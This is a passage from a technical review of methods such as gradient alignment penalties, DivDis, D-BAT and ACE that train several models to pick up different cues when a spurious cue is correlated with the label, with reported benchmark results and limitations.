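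Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, derive the penalty from how much one model's output changes when a small step in the input raises the other's output as fast as possible. For models $f$ and $g$ and a step of size $\epsilon$, this change is approximately $\epsilon\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g$. They also show that if you add a little random noise to an input, the cosine between the gradients equals the correlation between the resulting changes in the two outputs. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, apply a similar idea to security. An attacker's small change to an image is less likely to fool a whole ensemble if the change that most increases one member's error does not increase the others'.

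In their 2018 experiments, Ross and colleagues built data with eight input variables and four rules. Each rule used its own pair of variables and was enough to determine the label. Ordinary networks, logistic regression and decision trees all learned a mixture of the rules. Four networks trained with the gradient alignment penalty each learned something very close to a single rule. These results complicate the usual account of simplicity bias. Where no cue is much easier to learn than the rest, ordinary training may already use several, and the penalty makes each model use fewer.

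In the 2019 experiments, which used real tabular data, Ross and colleagues trained ensembles on the half of each dataset closest to the center and tested them on the outer half. Compared with networks that differed only in their random starting points, the penalty raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, but by at most 0.01 on the other three. In predicting deaths among intensive-care patients, it raised the area from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training records and made no difference with over a million. Ross and colleagues suggest that more rules can fit a dataset when it is small or selectively sampled. A large training set might then reduce the benefit, but only if it contains examples that distinguish the rules.

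Their medical case also shows a use for the individual models. Ordinary networks weakly linked high creatinine to survival, which confused the clinicians, because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. Other measurements in the data carried much of the same information. When the penalty divided these measurements among several models, one model linked high creatinine to death, as the clinicians expected.

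### The four-block collages

The clearest test of the penalty uses images made of four blocks. Teney and colleagues extended the two-part collages that Shah and colleagues had used to study simplicity bias. Each collage has a block with a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, one with a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number in SVHN, one with a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and one with a car or truck from CIFAR-10. In the 51,200 training collages, every block predicts the label perfectly.

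In each of the four test sets, one block predicts the label and the other three are randomized. A model that doesn't use the predictive block scores about 50%. Training the same small network on collages where only one block predicts the label shows how well it can use that block, and these scores serve as upper bounds.

| Training method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
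| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 98.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Spectral decoupling | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Alignment penalty, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Alignment penalty, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Alignment penalty, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

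Except for the upper bounds, each figure is the accuracy of the best model on that test set, so one row can describe four different models. All 32 ordinary models used only the handwritten digit, despite their different random seeds. Spectral decoupling did not help, as expected under complete correlation. Dropout, which hides random pixels during training, helped only slightly even at its best setting.

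With the alignment penalty, each of the other blocks was used by some models. Choosing the best of 96 models inflates the scores only slightly. Each test set has 10,240 collages, so the best of 96 models that guessed independently would score about 51%. The gap to the upper bound is larger for the harder blocks. The best SVHN model achieved 87% of the possible improvement from chance (50%) to the upper bound, and the best CIFAR-10 model achieved 63%. More models relied on the easier MNIST and Fashion-MNIST blocks than on the other two.

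A model that did well when one block was predictive usually scored near 50% when a different block was predictive. The penalty had produced a set of models that together used four cues, but no single model used all four.

Teney and colleagues had to train the models in parallel. When they trained them one after another, each new model used a different pixel of the same handwritten digit and never moved to another block. In an alternative method, Morwani and colleagues also train networks in sequence, but they remove from the data the main input directions that earlier networks used, so later networks cannot return to them. The resulting ensembles were more robust to random noise in real images, but such noise is a mild shift and doesn't test whether the networks use different concepts.

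### Smaller gains on natural images

For photographs and drawings, Teney and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of a large, frozen image network. A probe on a language model is also a small classifier trained on a frozen network, so these experiments are closer to activation monitoring than the collage experiments are.

In the BAR dataset, a model must identify a person's activity when the setting also predicts it. For example, the training images show people climbing rocks, and the test images show people climbing ice. PACS contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same seven classes, and a model must classify one style after training on the other three. The researchers then tested the model that did best on PACS paintings on detecting horses and people in photographs from another collection, VLCS.

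| Test | Ordinary training | Penalty on gradient size | Spectral decoupling | Alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, accuracy | 64.9% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| PACS paintings, accuracy | 85.7% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| VLCS, area under the ROC curve | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.797 |

These figures are for the best of 64 models. On BAR, the alignment penalty improved accuracy by about two points, but much simpler penalties did just as well. On PACS, it beat ordinary training by about one point, both on paintings and averaged over the four styles.

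The VLCS result is the best evidence that the penalty led to something useful, because the researchers chose the model on one dataset and evaluated it on another. The best other penalty they tried reached 0.763. But the comparison covers only two classes, and Teney and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across training runs.

The penalty also improved the average model on BAR, from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the combined vote of all 64 models, from 63.1% to 66.1%. Teney and colleagues explain that the average rose because ordinary training starts with simple models, so forcing models apart mostly makes them more complex, which happens to help on BAR. They stress that this benefit is not general, because the same pressure could make the average model worse if the intended cue were the simple one.

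### Where the penalty fails

All the best-model results above depend on labeled examples from the shifted data. For BAR, Teney and colleagues also used the test set to choose the penalty strength, and report finding no reliable way to choose it without such data. They present the best model's accuracy as what a perfect selection method could achieve, and argue that researchers who develop a single model often select on test results too, but less openly. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a developer who doesn't know how the data will shift still has no way to pick the right model.

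If labels from the shifted data are available, a modest number may be enough to choose a model. On the CIFAR-10 collages, about 100 labeled examples would give a 95% chance of ranking the 61.7% model above one model that guesses at random, but picking it out of 96 candidates would take more. People can sometimes use other information instead of labels, such as maps of which image regions each model responds to. These maps clearly separated the blocks in the collages, but they would be harder to interpret if the cues were tone and accuracy in a written answer.

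More fundamentally, two models can have perpendicular gradients and still rely on the same concept. Ross and colleagues describe two image classifiers that use alternate pixels, so their gradients don't overlap even though both detect the same object. Similarly, suppose one reward model used a response's word count and another used its character count. If these were separate inputs, the gradients would be perpendicular, but both models would reward padding.

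Networks can also satisfy the penalty by using inputs that never change. Some pixels in MNIST are black in every image, so a network can have a very large gradient on those pixels without changing its predictions on real images. These pixels then dominate the direction of the gradient, so two networks can have perpendicular gradients while using the digit in exactly the same way.

Because the relevant changes are those that can occur in the data, Ross and colleagues suggest first compressing the images into a few learned variables and applying the penalty to those. They tried this on simple shapes whose size, horizontal position and vertical position all predicted the label. The penalty separated the two position cues almost perfectly, but it separated size less well because the learned variables mixed size with position. The method therefore depends on a representation that already separates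 the cues reasonably well, which is hard to check for a cue that nobody has identified.

A related limit is that the Taylor argument describes only small steps from a training example, whereas a shift that reverses a cue may be a large step. Two models can have different gradients at every training example and still make the same predictions far from the training examples.

With too few models, each may mix the intended cue with spurious ones, but Teney and colleagues warn that with too many, several may each learn a different part of what should be one robust solution. For example, a reward model for technical answers might need to check the facts, the arithmetic and whether the answer addresses the question. If the penalty spread these checks over three models, choosing the best one would discard the other two checks.

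### Aligning weight gradients across environments

Fish and Fishr don't need a selection stage of this kind, but they do need training data divided into environments. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the weight gradients of the average loss in two environments. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the first environment changes the loss $L_2$ in the second approximately as follows:

$$L_2(\theta-\eta G_1)\approx L_2(\theta)-\eta\,G_1\cdot G_2,$$

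where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the dot product is positive, what the model learns from one environment also helps in the other. Fish rewards a large dot product. Fishr instead matches the variance of the gradients from individual examples across environments.

A penalty on gradient alignment can remove a spurious cue only if the cue behaves differently in different environments. Suppose a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and each cue takes the value 1 or −1. With logistic loss, the initial gradient on a cue's weight is $-(2p-1)/2$, where $p$ is the share of examples on which the cue matches the label.

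| Cue | Matches the label in environments 1 and 2 | Gradients on its weight | Contribution to the dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 75% and 75% | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Spurious, reverses between environments | 90% and 10% | −0.40 and 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Spurious, constant across environments | 90% and 90% | −0.40 and −0.40 | 0.16 |

Rewarding gradient alignment discourages the model from using a spurious cue that reverses between environments, because that cue's contribution to alignment is negative. A spurious cue that stays constant across environments contributes more than the intended cue does, so the reward does not discourage its use. Fishr has the same limitation, because it removes differences between environments and a constant cue produces none.

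Length may be close to such a cue in preference data. If the environments were the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, length would predict the label somewhat more strongly in some than in others, but it would still look like something the datasets have in common.

Even when environments differ in useful ways, the gains have been hard to reproduce. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with methods that use several environments. According to Teney and colleagues, no method beat ordinary training when researchers had only restricted access to the test environment. The apparent advantages had depended on heavy tuning and on stopping training at the point that gave the best test results. The comparison predates Fish and Fishr, so it doesn't settle how well they work, but it sets the standard they have to meet. Teney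 and colleagues add that PACS offers only three training styles, too few to determine which features will carry over to a fourth.

### Gradient repulsion after deployment

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the input-gradient penalty during test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained classifier using the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. Many test-time adaptation methods minimize the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which makes it more confident but not necessarily more accurate. In a two-class problem, for example, reversing every prediction leaves the entropy unchanged.

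Shamsi and colleagues demonstrated this underspecification by running an existing method, DeYO, with five random seeds on blurred images. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

The method keeps three copies of the classifier's normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and leaves all other weights fixed. It adapts the copies together, penalizing the dot product of their input gradients, and averages their predictions. (The paper's formula has a minus sign that would reward alignment, which contradicts the description in the text, so it is probably a misprint.) Averaging avoids having to select one model, but it also rules out using only the model with the right cue.

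Two of the tests contain a known spurious cue: color in ColoredMNIST and background in Waterbirds.

| Dataset | DeYO, one model | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 76.9% | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

On both datasets, keeping three copies alone accounts for about half the improvement. The reported accuracies are averages, so they don't show how the method performs on the groups where the cue is most misleading.

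Results on corrupted photographs are less consistent. On a mixture of 15 corruptions, a vision transformer reached 61.4% accuracy with the gradient penalty, against 60.6% for three copies without it and 57.8% for the best earlier method. With ResNet-50, the penalty gave only 34.4%, while SAR, an earlier single-model method, reached 38.1%. When the transformer adapted to one image at a time, directly rewarding different predictions gave slightly higher accuracy than the gradient penalty (63.4% versus 63.1%).

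Running three copies roughly triples the compute needed for each prediction, and using more than three improved accuracy little. If an oversight classifier adapted during use, people trying to evade it could also influence the unlabeled data it adapts to. Shamsi and colleagues tested image corruptions and changes of style, but not inputs chosen by an adversary.

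## Experiments with planted cues: forcing models to disagree

Two models can have perpendicular gradients at every training example and still give the same answers on new data. A more direct approach is to train several models that all fit the labels, but penalize them for giving the same answers on unlabeled inputs from the new setting. As with the gradient penalty, someone must then choose one of the models.

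Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version of this two-stage scheme DivDis. In their example, the labeled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can use either the animal or the background. The unlabeled photographs include some cows on sand. If two classifiers both fit the labels but give different answers for a cow on sand, they have probably learned different cues, and labeling that photograph is enough to choose between them.

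The scheme therefore needs unlabeled inputs on which the cues conflict. The mix rate is the share of unlabeled examples on which two cues give different answers. For more than two cues, Daniels and colleagues count every example on which at least two differ. At a mix rate of zero, the unlabeled data are as ambiguous as completely correlated training data, so adding more does not help. Methods that learn from several environments have a similar limit when the spurious cue is constant across them, and *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that even unlimited data may not overcome it.

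### Three penalties for agreement

DivDis trains one network with several output heads, which share everything except the last layer. Each head is a hypothesis. For two heads, let $P(a,b)$ be the share of unlabeled examples to which the first head gives answer $a$ and the second gives answer $b$, and let $P_1(a)$ and $P_2(b)$ be the shares for each head separately. DivDis adds to the usual classification loss a penalty on the mutual information,

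$$\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)} .$$

This is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that reversed all of another head's answers would still be using the same cue.

A head that labels every unlabeled photograph "cow" is independent of any other head, so requiring independence doesn't rule out this useless result. An optional second term does, by penalizing a head if the overall proportions of its answers differ from those the developer expects, such as the proportions in the labeled data.

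Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first model learns in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. The second fits the same labels while also minimizing the average over the unlabeled examples of

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to one of the two labels. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models' answers would differ if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. The loss reaches zero only if the models confidently give opposite answers on every unlabeled example. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both models at once was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution, which might be the right one.

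D-BAT is derived from a worst-case argument. Suppose some model fits the labels and is also right about the new data. The first model's error rate on the new data equals its rate of disagreement with this correct model, which cannot exceed its highest rate of disagreement with any model that fits the labels. Training a second model to disagree with the first as much as possible, while still fitting the labels, therefore gives an estimate of how wrong the first could be.

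They also prove that, in a simple case, the second model learns a new cue. Color and shape agree on every labeled example and conflict on every unlabeled one, and the first model uses color. The second model has to match the label when the cues agree and disagree with the first model when the cues conflict, and it can do both by using shape.

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, is meant for unlabeled data in which only some examples have conflicting cues. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Two heads can disagree in two ways, since either head can be the one that answers "cow". For each way, ACE finds the $k$ unlabeled examples on which the heads are already most likely to disagree like that, with $k$ set by the lower bound, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. When the first head is the one that answers "cow", the loss is

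$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T}\big[-\log p_1(x)-\log(1-p_2(x))\big],$$

where $T$ contains the $k$ examples with the largest $p_1(1-p_2)$. The other way of disagreeing has a matching term. ACE ignores the remaining unlabeled examples, so the heads remain free to agree on them.

These methods use smooth losses because gradient descent cannot directly optimize a count of disagreements. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that two losses related to D-BAT's can reach their optimum without maximizing the actual disagreement, even with unlimited data. They note that D-BAT's own loss also lacks a formal guarantee.

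### A worked example with four photographs

Suppose that partway through training, the heads give the probabilities below for four unlabeled photographs. Head 1 has begun to use the animal, and head 2 the background.

| Photograph | Head 1, probability of "cow" | Head 2, probability of "cow" | Chance that answers differ | D-BAT pushes head 2 towards | ACE pushes heads 1 and 2 towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
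| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | Camel | No push |
| Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | Cow | No push |
| Cow on sand | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 | Camel | Cow and camel |
| Camel on grass | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.54 | Cow | Camel and cow |

DivDis uses only averages over the four photographs. On average, both heads answer "cow" with probability 0.32 and both answer "camel" with probability 0.32, while each way of disagreeing has probability 0.18. Each head answers "cow" half the time, so independence would make all four probabilities 0.25. The mutual information is

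$$0.64\log\frac{0.32}{0.25}+0.36\log\frac{0.18}{0.25}\approx 0.040 .$$

To bring the penalty to zero, the heads must disagree 50% of the time instead of 36%. The labeled data, not the penalty, largely determine which photographs they disagree on. Both heads must still classify cows on grass and camels on sand correctly, so the extra disagreement has to come from photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass.

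D-BAT keeps head 1 fixed and adds a penalty that pushes head 2 towards the opposite answer on every photograph. The penalty is 1.71 on each of the first two photographs and 0.62 on each of the others, so it pushes hardest on the two familiar photographs, where it would make head 2 call a cow on grass a camel. Training on the labels counteracts this, so the result depends on the penalty's weight. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights from 1 to one millionth.

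With a lower bound of 0.5, ACE selects one photograph for each way the heads can disagree. The cow on sand is the most likely to get "cow" from head 1 and "camel" from head 2, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the camel on grass is the most likely to get the reverse. If the developer set the bound at 1, ACE would select the same two photographs for both ways and train the heads towards contradictory answers.

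If training succeeds, head 1 always identifies the animal and head 2 the background, so they disagree on two of the four photographs. The DivDis penalty and the ACE loss are then both zero, but the D-BAT loss is infinite because the heads agree with certainty on the other two. If the unlabeled data contained only the cow on sand and the camel on grass, the same heads would always disagree. The D-BAT loss would then be zero, and the mutual information that DivDis penalizes would be as high as possible. Pagliardini and colleagues use a case like this to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure, but their objection depends on a mix rate of 1.

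Daniels and colleagues prove the general rule for two heads. The correct pair minimizes the D-BAT loss only when the mix rate is 1, and the DivDis penalty only when the mix rate is what independent cues would produce, which is 0.5 if each cue is evenly balanced. It minimizes the ACE loss as long as the developer's lower bounds do not exceed the true rates.

### Recovering a neglected cue

Lee and colleagues took standard datasets and removed every labeled training example on which the cues conflict, so that the cues were completely correlated. In Waterbirds, this left only waterbirds on water and land birds on land. Their unlabeled data came from the original validation sets, which still contained such examples. They trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose between them. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

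| Dataset | Intended cue | Spurious cue | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird | Background | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | Open mouth | Lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Attractiveness | Smile | 50% | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI (text) | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Ordinary training had no labels from the new data, so these gaps overstate the benefit of the penalty. In a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues gave such labels to ordinary training and to a method that retrains only the last layer. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either with 128. Choosing the better of two independently trained models gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so selection alone was not enough. However, the Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the cues are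 independent there, as the DivDis penalty assumes.

Gains were smaller in a more realistic test on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many affected patients already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition that is also an easy cue. For patients without a drain, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. Lee and colleagues balanced the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain, which a developer could do only after identifying the shortcut.

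On the four-block collages from the previous section, the best of four DivDis heads reached 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing. These results are similar to those of 8 to 16 models trained with the gradient alignment penalty, although DivDis also had unlabeled collages in which the cues were uncorrelated. On the hardest block, cars and trucks, DivDis reached only 53.4%, little better than guessing. On larger collages, DivDis worked about as well, but the gradient penalty recovered only the handwritten digit.

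Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models with D-BAT and kept the one with higher accuracy on a labeled validation set, so they used more than a few labels. In the first three datasets below, the cues were completely correlated in the training data, and the spurious cue was random in the validation and test data. They also tested D-BAT with unlabeled data from a different source than the test data.

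| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabeled data like the test data | D-BAT, unlabeled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, with color as the spurious cue | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (five digits only) |
| Clothing, with a digit as the spurious cue | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Cars and trucks, with a digit as the spurious cue | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds, original version | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested |
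| Camelyon17, tumors in tissue images | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The planted-cue results show that forced disagreement can recover a cue that ordinary training ignores. On Camelyon17, which has no planted cue, forced disagreement helped whether the unlabeled images came from the test hospital or a third hospital. DivDis reached 90.4% on the same task, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabeled data. On Office-Home, which has photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of objects, D-BAT made almost no difference to the best single model.

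Daniels and colleagues compared all three methods on the original Waterbirds, where a few training birds have mismatched backgrounds. They measured how well one head identified the bird and the other the background. ACE with a bound of 0.5 scored 92.8% on birds and 90.7% on backgrounds, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis and 60.2% and 68.7% for D-BAT. They suggest that D-BAT's first model learned a mixture of the cues, so disagreeing with it did not lead the second model to a distinct cue. When they trained the first model on background labels, the second model's accuracy on birds rose to 89.6%. D-BAT thus works best when simplicity bias is strong enough to make the first model use a single cue.

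### Disagreement without a new cue

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT can fail if the second model can learn to tell labeled data from unlabeled data more easily than it can learn another cue. It can then copy the first model on inputs that resemble the labeled data and reverse the first model's answers on everything else. This fits the labels and produces disagreement on all the unlabeled examples, even though the second model still uses the first model's cue. Large networks can learn to do this more easily, which is one reason the researchers gave the penalty a weight of one millionth on Camelyon17.

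The DivDis penalty discourages exact reversal, but one head could still become independent of the other by using an irrelevant feature on the new inputs. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in ACE, whose heads may disagree because of unrelated features while still fitting the labels.

Most of the planted-cue experiments avoid this problem because their unlabeled images contain the same objects as the labeled ones in new combinations. A monitor's labeled and unlabeled data could be much easier to tell apart. If the labeled transcripts came from an older language model and the unlabeled ones from its successor, differences in wording might be enough to distinguish them. The same problem may explain part of D-BAT's drop from 73.3% to 58.0% on cars and trucks, since the unlabeled images in the 58.0% case showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

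### Generated images in place of real ones

Inputs with conflicting cues may be rare or expensive to collect. Pagliardini and colleagues tried to make them by altering training examples slightly until the two models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane, but they report that it fails for deep networks on complex inputs, where tiny, meaningless changes are usually enough to make the models disagree.

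Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, instead used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set. They trained it only on images whose cues were completely correlated, yet it produced some images with new combinations, such as hearts in colors that no heart in the training data had. They call these images counterfactuals. Early in training, many images had new combinations but looked unrealistic, and late in training the model mostly reproduced the combinations in its training data. The most useful images generally came from the middle of training.

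They then trained ensembles of 100 networks on the correlated data, with a penalty for agreeing on 3,000 generated images. Without a penalty, every network relied mainly on the same cue. The table gives the share of networks that relied mainly on a different cue. "Best penalty" is whichever of five disagreement penalties produced the highest share.

| Dataset | Usual cue | Best penalty, real images | Best penalty, generated images | DivDis-style penalty, generated images |
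|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored shapes | Color | 16% | 11% | 6% |
| UTKFace portraits | Ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 2% |
| CelebA portraits | Pale skin | 14% | 9% | 0% |

Generated images had a real but limited effect, and most networks kept the usual cue even with real images. Accuracy also fell, from an average of 86% to 65% on ordinary correlated images with the penalty that moved the most CelebA networks. The researchers classified each network by the cue on which it was most accurate, so a network that had learned very little could count as having moved to a new cue. For example, in an earlier version of the work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), one penalty moved 46% of the UTKFace networks away from ethnicity, but their average accuracy was 59% on a task where guessing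 gives 50%. In the later paper, the researchers also chose the strength of each penalty using real images with uncorrelated cues, so the method still needed some of them.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) avoid using extra images in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* by penalizing agreement mainly on the training examples where the ensemble's loss is highest. They trained networks on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Averaging five networks trained this way gave 43.0% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for five ordinary networks, 37.8% for D-BAT and 36.3% for DivDis. But this approach cannot separate completely correlated cues, because both cues give the same answer on every training example and a network that disagrees there must contradict both.

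### Choosing a hypothesis

Choosing between the heads takes the fewest labels when developers label the examples on which the heads differ most. On images that pair a digit with a car or truck, Lee and colleagues needed one such label to find the better head, whereas labeling examples at random took up to 32. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why a single model's uncertainty is a worse guide to what to label. A classifier that uses the background would classify a cow on sand as a camel with high confidence, so a developer who labeled only low-confidence examples would miss that photograph.

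For labels on random examples, Lee and colleagues prove that the following number is enough to find the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, a 50-point difference and 95% confidence, this is about 35 labels. With 96 heads it rises only to about 66, but if the difference between two heads is 10 points, it is almost 880. Choosing is therefore cheap when the heads have learned clearly different cues and expensive when each has learned a similar mixture.

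A person can again use maps of the image regions that each head responds to in place of labels. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the maps for a single training image were enough to show that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. This works only if the person already knows which cue is intended and can recognize it in the maps.

If two reward models disagree because one uses length and the other correctness, new labels from people who favor long answers may select the wrong model. The new labels on disputed examples must be more reliable than the original ones, so labelers may need to take more time or check facts.

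Even with perfect labels, a developer cannot select a cue that none of the heads has learned. With real preference data, one head might use length and the other formatting, and labels on the examples where they disagree would not reveal that both use the wrong cue. When two heads give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is always right, so the better head scores at least 50% on those examples however poor both are. The developer would also need labels on randomly chosen examples from the new data to find out whether the selected head is good enough to use. If it is not, the developer could train more heads, but Benoit and colleagues found that this does not solve the problem in practice.

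## Stress tests of forced disagreement

Benoit and colleagues reached that conclusion by keeping the labeled data fixed while varying the unlabeled data, the network and the number of hypotheses. They assumed someone would always pick the best hypothesis, so the failures they report come from training, not from choosing the wrong hypothesis.

### Two rules on a square

The simplest test uses points on a square. A point's true label is positive if the point is in the right half, while a spurious rule labels it positive if it is in the lower half. All the labeled points come from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. The rules conflict in the other two quarters.

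Every model in this test separates the classes with a straight line through the center. Benoit and colleagues assume that ordinary training produces the spurious rule, then ask what a new model learns when a penalty pushes it to disagree with that rule on unlabeled points. To make the comparison fair, they use a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another, as D-BAT does.

D-BAT provably produces the true rule when every unlabeled point is a conflict, and DivDis provably does so when half of them are. The DivDis penalty is lowest when the new model disagrees with the spurious rule on exactly half of the unlabeled points. If the new model also fits the labels, all of this disagreement must fall on conflicts, so at a mix rate of $m$ the model disagrees with the spurious rule on a share $1/(2m)$ of them. The spurious rule is wrong on every conflict, so this share is also the new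 model's accuracy on conflicts.

D-BAT fails more abruptly. If both models are certain of their answers, the penalty becomes infinite when they agree on even one unlabeled point. Once the unlabeled data include points like the labeled ones, the best new model exactly reverses the spurious rule and contradicts every label.

| Mix rate | DivDis, accuracy on conflicts | DivDis, accuracy elsewhere | D-BAT, accuracy on conflicts | D-BAT, accuracy elsewhere |
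|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Real classifiers are never completely certain. When Benoit and colleagues trained classifiers with D-BAT, its line turned gradually from the true rule towards the reversal as the mix rate fell. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

Pagliardini and colleagues based their objection to mutual information on nearly the same square, with unlabeled points only where the rules conflict. Lee and colleagues put unlabeled points in all four quarters, a mix rate of 0.5. Each method works at only one mix rate, and each team demonstrated its method at that rate.

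### The same test on images

On images that join a digit to a car or truck, D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5. At other rates, accuracy was up to 30 points lower, and both methods' accuracy approached chance as conflicts between the cues disappeared. The pattern remained when Benoit and colleagues chose the best penalty weight separately for each mix rate, using labeled data in which the cues were independent.

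The effect was much smaller on CelebA portraits, where the label was hair color and the spurious cue was gender. The table gives average accuracy.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at its predicted conflict rate, but moving between rates of 0.5 and 1 lowered average accuracy by less than two points, and DivDis matched D-BAT even where D-BAT should have had the advantage. Having no conflicts lowered accuracy far more. These averages don't rule out a serious problem, because they can hide larger changes in small groups such as blond men. However, the 30-point drop was measured with a small network on an artificial dataset.

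### Changing the network

Benoit and colleagues also trained both methods on ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. All the pretraining used ImageNet photographs, with or without labels. On Waterbirds, with bird and background completely correlated in training, they measured worst-group accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. On Office-Home, which has no planted cue, they measured average accuracy. Six of the ten combinations show the range of results.

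| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
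| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| Vision transformer, without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| Vision transformer, without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

The gap between the best and second-best combination ranged from about 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and dataset. No combination came first on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor, since the MAE transformer scored highest on ImageNet but did badly in these tests.

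On Waterbirds, DivDis clearly beat guessing with only one of the ten combinations, a ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. Both original papers used that pretraining. Neither pretraining nor forced disagreement was enough alone. The pretrained network reached 30.1% with ordinary training, and D-BAT reached 15.0% without pretraining. With the pretrained ResNet-50, DivDis scored 70.5%, compared with the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues had turned off DivDis's data augmentation and used a different version of the images.

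Office-Home supports a weaker conclusion because ordinary training varied with the network almost as much as the other methods did, so most of that sensitivity does not come from forced disagreement. D-BAT improved on ordinary training by at most six points, and DivDis did worse than it on seven of the ten combinations.

### When the right network depends on the unlabeled data

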